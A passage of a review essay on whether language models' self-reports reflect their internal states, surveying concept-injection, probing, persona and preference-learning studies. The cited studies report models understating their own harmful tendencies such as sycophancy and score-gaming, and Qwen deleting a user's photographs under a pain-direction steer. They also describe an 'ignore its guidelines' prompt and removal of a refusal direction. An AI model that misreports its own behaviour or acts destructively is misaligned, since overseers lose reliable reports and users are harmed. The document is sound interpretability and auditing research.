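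*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that comparing subjects' answers with observers' answers is a confounded test of access. A reader who had noticed what swayed her might give the same answer as an observer with a good theory, so matching answers do not show that she lacked access. A later reanalysis of the job-application data found signs that the readers had some access. But when the answers match, a researcher learns nothing from her report that the observer could not have supplied. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that none of the studies showed that people could never report such influences accurately.

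Those studies mostly compared groups, but *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found individuals giving reasons that could not have been theirs. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of these swaps at once and at most 26 percent in all. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. But a few described the face they had originally picked, praising a smile while holding a picture of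 a solemn woman, so the original choice still influenced some explanations.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave the best-known defence of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people can reliably report information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but have to infer anything they never attended to. In card-sorting experiments they cite, people who said where they were about to put each card did put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They attributed most of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected to questions about things people had never attended to. For example, a shopper cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another experimental group, because she never compared herself with them. Many of the questions also came too late, or contained enough background for people to answer without remembering anything. Ericsson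 and Simon acknowledged that nobody had recorded what the participants were attending to, so their explanation of the failures is partly a prediction of their theory.

Their distinction limits what the human studies can show about language models. Haiku's claim that it carried the one, and the explanations in Eftekharizadeh's experiments that left out the expert's advice, fail to explain causes. A model could fail in that way and still correctly report something it is representing at that moment.

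### Where the words came from

Researchers can search the text that some language models were trained on, whereas nobody can list every sentence a person has heard about feelings. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did this for two families of small models whose developers released intermediate versions. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of text assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. OLMo 2 was trained on newer text that includes them. Its developers also released a version from each later stage of training, starting with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and then preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to shift the model towards replies like the preferred one in each pair. Šekrst gave the models the same 32 test items at 66 points during their initial training, repeated them after each later stage with eight chat questions added, and collected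 about 90,000 continuations.

She also counted phrases in the training text. The table below gives their occurrences per billion tokens, with Dolma standing in for the text of OLMo 2's initial training.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

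OLMo 2 did not pick up the standard denial from the chatbot transcripts in its initial training, although Šekrst had expected it to. After four trillion tokens, the model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 and "access" a probability of 0.96 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Fine-tuning on only 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue raised "feelings" to 0.25. Before fine-tuning, the model could portray a machine talking about itself, but it mostly did so in fiction. Of the 765 continuations in which it spoke as an AI in the first person, 74 percent came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot.

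The finished model's answers depended heavily on how Šekrst asked. It answered no to "Are you conscious?" 23 times out of 25. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times, although the instruction didn't hint at either answer. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with riverside walks and birdsong.

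Developers wrap each message to an assistant in markers, hidden from users, that show whose turn it is to speak. The largest effect came when Šekrst removed these markers, which cut the share of answers in which the model spoke as an AI from 33.8 to 5.2 percent. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model how an assistant talks on its turn more than it gave the model a settled view of itself.

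All the models had 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards, and most of the questions were about consciousness and feelings. The results may therefore not carry over to a leading assistant's account of why it chose option B. But they show that a model can learn a fluent, confident and consistent-sounding denial at an identifiable stage of training, from text that someone chose.

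### Reference and causation

Šekrst argues that a self-report must meet two conditions to count as testimony about the state it describes. One of them, Reference, is that "I" refers to the system producing the report. Models fail this condition before fine-tuning, when "I" refers to whatever character the text implies. Šekrst does not insist that finished assistants fail it, because one could reasonably hold that "I" in an assistant's turn refers to the deployed system, whatever the system goes on to say.

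The Causation condition requires the state to help produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining has the same content as a live remark, but a listener can't learn anything about today's weather from it. The condition amounts to grounding, treated as a requirement on evidence.

Šekrst draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a signal carries information about a source only if it depends on that source in some lawful way. A fuel gauge stuck at half is right whenever the tank is half full, but it never carries information about the fuel. By the same standard, OLMo 2's denials carry information, but about the example dialogues, since different dialogues would have produced different denials. Šekrst doesn't require the dependence to be strict, and accepts a hedged law linking state to report, because such a law supports a claim about what the model would have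 said in a different state. A stuck gauge can also be right many times in a row, so a run of correct reports is not enough.

The argument applies equally to reports that people find reassuring. If training explains why one model says it fears being switched off, it also explains why another says it has no feelings, and neither statement is evidence about what is happening inside the model. Preference training doesn't correct this, because the people or programs choosing between two replies see only the replies, so nothing in the process would reveal a false denial.

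Šekrst concludes that these models have not met the Causation condition, which is a weaker claim than that they violate it. A complete history of a sentence's wording does not settle whether some internal state also helps to produce the sentence. To show that one does, researchers would have to identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports. For example, they could subtract a model's average activations when it denies being conscious from its average activations when it claims to be, then add the difference back to its activations. If the model then claims to be conscious more often, they may have found only the mechanism that produces the claim.

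Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even a proven causal link between a model's internal state and its report would not amount to introspection. Someone who introspects a pain cannot be right that somebody is in pain but wrong about who it is. A model that judges its own settings by reading what it has just written is using public evidence, and could draw the same conclusion about another model from that model's text. This is a reasonable account of what makes human self-knowledge distinctive. But a report that reliably varied with a model's intention to mislead would be useful to an auditor even if it did not count as introspection.

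### Stable answers that training can move

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) found that models' self-reports can be very stable, which they would not be if they were only noise. The group had earlier given human personality questionnaires to 50 models, and it used the patterns that best separated one model from another to build a 48-item questionnaire with two scales. Scale A covers claims that assistants usually learn to disown, such as "my emotions get out of control" and "gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scale B covers warmth, absorption and meaning, with items like "even little things can make me happy". When the group repeated the original items after eight months, the models' scores correlated at 0.93 with the earlier ones.

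They then gave the questionnaire to 206 models with downloadable weights, from 11 organisations. They could score 67 of these both before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised B in 62 of the 67, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose for every organisation's models. Plisiecki and colleagues call this persona installation, because training adds a warm character with an inner life that it is allowed to describe.

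Post-training affected A less uniformly. The average hardly moved, but individual models shifted by as much as 0.4 in either direction. Among post-trained models, the larger ones claimed such states less readily (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while before post-training size made almost no difference. The group calls the underlying process attribution gating, because a gated model does not say of itself what it readily says for someone else. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores agreed with distress items at an average of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when playing a typical person. One Qwen model's A score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 in a single course of post-training.

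The evidence for gating is weaker than the evidence for persona installation, because the link with size was not among the group's original predictions and needs testing on new models. But the comparison that shows the rise in B measures the effects of training and format together, because models without post-training can't follow the chat format and the group had to question them in plain text. Format could account for a good part of the rise, given how much changed when Šekrst removed the hidden markers.

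A psychologist would take answers that hardly changed in eight months as a sign that the questionnaire measured something about the person. Here it does measure something about the model, but possibly only a policy about what to say. Stability over time also did not guarantee stability across framings. When the group asked models about their own functional equivalents of human states, the ranking of models on B correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking from the ordinary instructions.

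### Predicting oneself, or assistants in general

Models' answers about their behaviour are easier to check than their answers about their feelings, because nobody has an independent measure of a model's feelings. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models from six companies to predict how they would behave in nine existing tests, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and gaming a task's scoring. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers exam questions and then faces a user who insists that its correct answer is wrong. They measured how often the model gave in on each exam subject, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They did the same for the other tests and averaged the results.

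When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour, averaging +0.04. Framing the question as a conflict between the model's values raised the average to +0.09. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour raised it to +0.22, perhaps because a model can answer that without stating a particular rate. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user, on any subject.

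More information improved models' predictions of their own behaviour, but the improvement did not suggest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of control as Nisbett and Wilson, but replaced the observers with other models and with questions about AI in general. After models saw the exact test questions, their answers about themselves predicted their own behaviour at +0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted it at +0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it at +0.35. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). Seeing a model's record helped the model itself predict its behaviour less than it helped a separate model acting as an analyst.

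The one dependable effect of asking a model about itself was to make its predictions more flattering. Working from descriptions alone, models understated harmful behaviour, and predicted about 15 percentage points less of it for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of ability, asking about the model itself raised the predicted scores instead. Larger, more recent models were not clearly better at predicting themselves, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

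Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly have a theory of how AI assistants behave, which they probably learned from text about assistants. Reports drawn from such a theory can be accurate without being grounded, as when a model says it is a transformer. The study did find slight evidence of self-knowledge. After controlling for what other models' behaviour predicted, the models' predictions from the exact questions still had a small correlation (+0.12) with their own behaviour, though some of that may reflect skill at reading the questions. The study also could not fully distinguish a model that does not know how it behaves from one that knows and misreports it.

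In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a strong model's stated probability was a good guide to its decisions about the same case. Blandfort and Pawar asked instead about tendencies across many cases, and they suggest why these might be harder to report. The model may compute its estimate for one case while processing the prompt, so training could connect words to that estimate. But how often it gives in to users across a hundred conversations is a consequence of its weights, and no single pass through the network has to represent that rate. Their study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a model's reports of how it would generally behave, but much weaker evidence against trusting reports of its present state.

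### How learned words could come to track a state

The strongest reply to the deflationary view is that people learn to talk about their feelings too. A child learns "it hurts" from adults who can see the grazed knee but cannot feel the pain, and the phrase still comes to depend on the pain. Šekrst accepts this, but in her view human reports are credible because independent evidence shows that they depend on internal states. They vary in regular ways with the strength of a stimulus, and researchers can measure how well people judge their own performance separately from the performance itself. Nisbett and Wilson also found cases where human reports fail, and psychologists discount reports in those cases. So the origin of a model's vocabulary cannot show that its reports are empty, but it does mean that we should not assume otherwise without independent evidence.

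The comparison with children also suggests which of a model's reports are most likely to have become grounded. Adults can correct a child who misuses "it hurts" because pain usually has visible causes and effects. Trainers can sometimes correct a model in a similar way without seeing its activations. If they reward it for saying "I'm not sure" before wrong answers and penalise it for saying so before right ones, the model will earn more reward if its use of those words comes to depend on an internal state that predicts error. Smolin and Wilder's results are what one would expect if training had linked reports of confidence to such a state, though they do not prove it. Trainers cannot correct "I am afraid of being switched off" in this way, because they can judge only whether the sentence is a suitable thing for an assistant to say.

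Reports of reasons fall between these cases. A trainer could check "I chose B because the expert recommended it" by removing the expert and seeing whether the answer changed, but a person choosing the better of two replies does not run this test. Training that checks self-descriptions against the facts has had limited success so far. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records, but the gains did not spread widely to other behaviour. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched the models as they were before fine-tuning.

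## Whether reports are caused by the states they describe

To test whether a report meets Šekrst's Causation condition, Lindsey uses concept injection, which changes a model's internal state while the prompt stays the same.

### How concept injection works

The first step is to build a vector for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at the last token before the reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average, which removes whatever the prompts have in common:

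v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(w) over other words w

He then tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. As the model processes the question and writes its answer, he adds the vector to its activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation at a token and α sets the strength of the injection. On control trials he adds nothing. The prompt is the same on both kinds of trial, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the vector.

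Lindsey tried this on nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. The two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. None of the models reported an injection in 100 control trials.

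At these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose a researcher injects a concept on half of all trials and counts only full successes as "yes". A "yes" then makes an injection very likely. Even if the false-alarm rate were about 3 percent, roughly the highest rate compatible with 100 control trials without a false alarm, the probability of an injection would be 87 percent. A "no" lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 percent.

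In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected state had affected the model's words, but the model did not report it. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

### Four criteria and the first controls

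Three of Lindsey's four requirements for an introspective report are accuracy, grounding and internality. Internality means that the state must influence the report through processes inside the network, not through words the model has already written. A report fails this requirement if the model infers that something is steering it from the fact that it keeps mentioning bread.

The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation: the model must represent that it is in a state before it reports being in it. If an injected vector for love only makes "love" the most likely word after "I am thinking about", the resulting sentence may be true even if the model never represented itself as thinking anything. Asking the model whether there is an injected thought makes this shortcut harder, because a vector for love has no obvious tendency to produce the word "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that his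 evidence for this criterion is only indirect.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, as it should have if it just made the model more agreeable. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong as the concept vectors before the model reported anything, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. The model might also have said yes because that let it talk about the injected concept, so Lindsey told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18 percent of injections.

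Another of his experiments comes closer to reports of intention. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of bread. Injecting the vector after the filled-in word had no such effect.

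So the model's answer depends partly on its earlier activations, as a report of a prior intention should. But the answer is wrong about why the word appeared, because the experimenter put it there. The invented reason resembles the explanations that Johansson and colleagues collected for choices people had not made.

### Reaching the report by another route

Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that an intervention may also cause an accurate report by a path that does not pass through the state it describes. For example, a bread vector might put the model into a certain state and separately make the word "bread" more likely. The report would then be correct even if the state did nothing to produce it. This resembles Davidson's deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a movement in the wrong way.

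To avoid this, Morris and Plunkett recommend an intervention that could plausibly lead to an accurate report only through the state itself. They thought Lindsey's yes-or-no question came closest to meeting this standard, since a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. In a later note, they accepted that even this question might not avoid the problem.

A model's report can also be accurate because the model inferred it from the text of the prompt. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed that a model can learn from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the network had processed them in context, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also scrambled the labels used to train the original probe, so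 that the new labels still reflected the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The earlier results therefore give no evidence that the model consulted its activations.

Singh and colleagues grant that concept injection passes this test, because the text contains no clue about the vector. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also removed the vector before asking about it. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed, then switched the steering off and asked about injections. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them as it continues, so with the wording fixed and the steering off, the injection could affect the answer only through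 those stored results.

### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) control most tightly for the visible text. Their prompt contains ten labelled words, and they inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the affected word, or with "none". They score only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so the model can't use words it has already written, and no second model has to judge a free-form reply.

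Zou and colleagues tested three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models identified the position of the injected concept vector 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten positions. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers typed the concept's name into the prompt instead of injecting its vector, and fell below chance when they injected random vectors of the same size. But false alarms were common under some labels. With digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of the trials without an injection. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration, so the hit rates are not typical of concepts in general.

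They then looked for the parts of the network responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In the middle layers they found sets of 32 heads, which they call gate heads, that affect whether the model reports a position at all. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a run without an injection made the model name positions more often, and copying them the other way made it answer "none" more often. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, the models most often named that word, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

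Zou and colleagues also gave the gate heads and router heads conflicting information, taking the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models' answers matched the router heads' position on about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position on 3 to 5 percent. When the gate heads had their outputs from a run without an injection, supplying the router heads with a position did not fully restore the reports. So in these models, information about an injection can reach the router heads without reaching the answer.

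The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. Injections that models located well changed the gate heads' main input only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injections they located badly. But the heads were 1.2 to 1.8 times as responsive to the change from the well-located injections, because it lay closer to the directions the heads read. A bigger internal change is therefore not always easier for a model to report.

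Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar two-stage arrangement in other components of Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain late features push the model towards answering no. An injection activates many earlier features, each providing a little evidence of a disturbance, and together they suppress the late ones. Restoring the late features to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

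Macar and colleagues also traced this ability to a stage of training by testing successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. Neither the original text predictor nor the version trained on example dialogues could tell injected trials from controls, but the next version, trained on pairs of better and worse replies, could. This is surprising because the people or programs that choose between replies never see the activations. Šekrst doubted for this reason that preference training could correct a false denial. Macar and colleagues found that training on preferences about any of the subjects they tried was enough, so the dependence of reports on activations seems to be a by-product of the training rather than something anyone rewarded.

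Training also hides some of the model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They suggest that when the model learned to deny having thoughts, it also learned to deny having injected ones.

### What the models detect

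In a typical concept-injection trial, the claims "a researcher has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are either both true or both false. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added what they call the gaslight condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also reported many gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers let them choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the basic result but failed the three-way test. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They point out that a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever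 some number passed a threshold would often be right without representing its own states.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. They disagree with Singh's group partly about what "introspection" requires. The two groups can both accept the evidence that these reports depend on something inside the network but do not reliably distinguish tampering with the activations from a strange prompt. An auditor who wanted to use a model's reports to detect tampering would need them to make that distinction.

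Models also seem better at detecting that something has happened than at identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B detected 53.9 percent of injections but identified only 13.9 percent. Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7 percent and identified 12.9 percent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time.

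Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, and name the right concept only because steering towards bread makes a model talk about bread. Three further experiments support this:

- When they made the model say the concept's name before the question, correct naming improved more than detection did.
- When they stopped steering before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but the models mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers.
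- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer and correct ones often later, after as many as 43 words.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence. The model that graded the answers was told to be extremely lenient, so it may have passed near misses as correct, which would make the remaining errors look less related to the injected concept than the models' errors really were. Detection also needed careful controls, because at many layers the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. On 29 percent of trials at one of the better layers, a strongly steered Qwen said it could feel that it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

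Identification was more successful in one other case. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process images as well as text. Given a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B named the exact injected concept on 31.3 percent of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but on only 3.3 percent when asked, under the same steering, for the first word that came to mind. Ordinary steering towards a word doesn't easily explain that difference, so the content-agnostic account may not fit every model.

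The ability was fragile, however, and none of the other five models clearly showed it. When the image contained an unrelated object, Gemma's rate of correct reports fell from about 35 percent to 3 percent. Doubling the strength of the injection led Gemma to report seeing the injected object on 51 percent of trials, which shows that a report can have the right content but be wrong about its source.

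### When the question changes the state

In all these experiments, researchers plant a state in a model and test whether the model detects it. Researchers who assess models' welfare more often ask a model to rate a state that may have arisen during a conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four such states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn of 100 conversations per model, they asked the model for ratings from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was right now. They left these questions and answers out of the rest of the conversation so that one rating could not influence the next.

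Steering a model along a probe's direction moved the corresponding rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Averaged over the models, the shift was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. The ratings therefore depend to some extent on the activations. The researchers compared these effects with those of random directions in only two small models, where only four of the eight effects were larger than every random one.

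The ratings were much less useful as measurements of the state before the question. Across the conversations, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus drifted down while the ratings of the same states drifted up. Even where a rating and its probe had a clear positive association, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2 percent of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6 percent for its reading at the start of the answer. Martorell and Bianchi found that the question had moved the probed state, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

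This complicates the advantage that exact reruns seemed to give researchers over Davidson, whose subjects changed their preferences as he asked about them. Rerunning a model restores its state before the question, but the answer still comes from activations that the question has altered. A model could in principle recover its earlier state from the earlier tokens, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that these models did. The association is stronger after the question, but this may be partly because a probe at that point picks up the number the model is about to give.

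The ratings were also unspecific. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Larger models' ratings were no more specific. A rise in a model's happiness rating under steering therefore does not show that the rating measures happiness.

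### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

A state can also strongly affect a model's behavior while barely affecting its reports about itself. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other discomfort. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they did neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. To test what could be inferred from the altered text alone, he also asked the same question about the same text with the direction removed.

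The pain direction strongly affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5 32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain direction and in 16 to 29 percent under a sadness direction. But Qwen never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. In one condition, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text. Leaving the direction on during the question, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, made little difference, with no model naming pain in more than 1.9 percent of trials.

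When the models began their reports, a probe could still tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 percent from the altered text alone. Ferrara also trained small additions to the models on 80 tasks. The text was identical in every condition, so the models could get the answer only from their activations. The trained models named the state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks, but they named states outside the training set in at most 6 percent of trials.

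"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state, since Llama, when steered with the direction, completed "I feel" with words like "guilty" and "ashamed" and never with words for physical pain. That might explain why a model wouldn't choose the label "pain", but not why Qwen2.5 32B said in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. Ferrara found slightly more dependence for other emotions. In 6 of 20 comparisons, steered models named sadness or fear more often when asked about themselves than when judging a neutral passage by someone else.

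At higher strengths, that comparison with a neutral passage is essential. Llama named pain in 37.8 percent of reports about itself, but under the same steering it also found pain in 38.3 percent of neutral passages, so the first figure can't be counted as a success on its own.

### Why causal dependence is not yet a law

The evidence is strongest that models' reports that something has changed, or of where it changed, depend on an injected disturbance. This dependence remains after controlling for agreeableness, clues in the text and inference from the model's own words, and researchers can weaken it by altering particular components. Reports of what the disturbance was about depend on it less reliably. Affective ratings depend on internal directions but don't track the particular state they name. Reports depend very little on injected pain until researchers train the model to report it.

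This kind of dependence requires only that some change in the state would change the report. A hedged law also requires the model to report the state fairly reliably when it is present and not to report it when it is absent, including in new cases. A faulty thermometer that responds to humidity as well as heat still depends on the temperature, but nobody can read the temperature from it without knowing the humidity. Similarly, Martorell and Bianchi's ratings depend on the model's state, but nobody can read the state from them without knowing what else affects them.

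A hedged law for detection could be that adding a sufficiently strong concept vector at a suitable layer makes a preference-trained model more likely to report an injected thought. Tests on new concepts give this law some support. But it relates added numbers to words, and doesn't cover beliefs or intentions. Nor can we infer a law about those from it, because, as *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues, a mechanism for reporting one kind of internal state need not work for others.

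This mechanism may have particular trouble detecting an intention to mislead. The components that Macar and colleagues identified respond to disturbances, and an injected thought about bread stands out because nothing in the conversation calls for it. A model would presumably form an intention to mislead a user in response to the conversation, so there might be no anomaly to detect. Testing reports of such states requires a state the model acquired in a more ordinary way, such as a preference learned in training.

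## Whether the link holds beyond the cases in which it was found

Preferences that models learn in training allow a more demanding test than injected concepts do. If a law connects these preferences to the models' reports of them, it should also hold for preferences, wordings, training stages and models that nobody had examined when the law was proposed.

### Preferences learned from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision; Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 for how much the character cared about it. (These are not the network's weights.) The models trained on 50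 choices by each character but never saw the character's weights.

To score an option, one rescales each attribute x so that it runs from 0 to 1 over its range, multiplies it by its weight w and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The character picks the option with the higher score. Suppose that Prometheus is choosing between two hotels and has the weights in this table.

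| Attribute and range | Hidden weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre (0–10 miles) | −20 | 3 | 5 | −6 | −10 |
| Room size (200–600 square feet) | 40 | 500 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| Guest rating (1–5 stars) | −60 | 4 | 3 | −45 | −30 |
| Noise (30–70 decibels) | 100 | 40 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Age of building (0–50 years) | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
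| Total | | | | 4 | 40 |

Prometheus takes hotel B, although hotel A is closer, larger, quieter, newer and better rated.

After the training, the researchers offered the models new pairs of options and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind their choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, and correlated the answers with the estimates. Suppose a model has learned Prometheus's weights exactly. If it reports −40, 20, −30, 90 and 60, in the order of the table, the correlation is 0.94. If it reports what most guests would want, such as −60, 50, 100, −80 and −30, the correlation is −0.62. The second report would correlate well with the weights of a character with ordinary tastes, so over many random characters the correlation for such reports should average about zero.

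The models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not trained on the choices, gave reports that hardly correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. The models also could not have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because no conversation contained both the choices and the reports.

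Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to state the right weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. For these characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The best result the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Some of the gain may come from learning to use a scale from −100 to 100, which would carry over to new characters without giving the models better access to their preferences.

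So the link between preference and report extends to new cases, as Goodman's account of lawlike statements requires, although every case was a choice between options with five listed attributes. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies a wider kind of generalisation, in models that came to misbehave broadly after training on narrow examples. A model trained on obvious lies might report that it can say the moon is made of cheese, which only paraphrases a training example, or that it gives false information, which describes its behaviour beyond those examples.

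Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the reports were grounded. Fifty choices contain enough information for an outsider to estimate the five weights by regression, so training could have taught the models separately how to choose for Prometheus and how to describe him. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may be drawing on stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring what they do. That knowledge could go out of date if later training changed the choices.

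### Accurate reports that arrive late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Using open models allowed them to look for a common cause of the choices and the reports. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to every layer, on the characters' choices. They never trained these models to report a preference.

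The largest model learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report its preferences accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, after further training on choices alone, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who tested the reports at the earlier checkpoint would have concluded that the model could not describe its preferences, even though it could do so after more of the same training.

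How well the models reported their weights depended heavily on their size, though all five learned to choose about equally well, with correlations near 0.9. Before this training, every model except the smallest could report its weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences broke the connection between choices and reports, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to restore it.

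The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative scores, so they tended to report liking what they chose against. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain this. Ordinary taste does not obviously explain it either, because reports based on taste should average about zero. Unless the sample of 32 characters was unusual, the reports, though inaccurate, must still have carried some information about the learned preferences, with the sign reversed.

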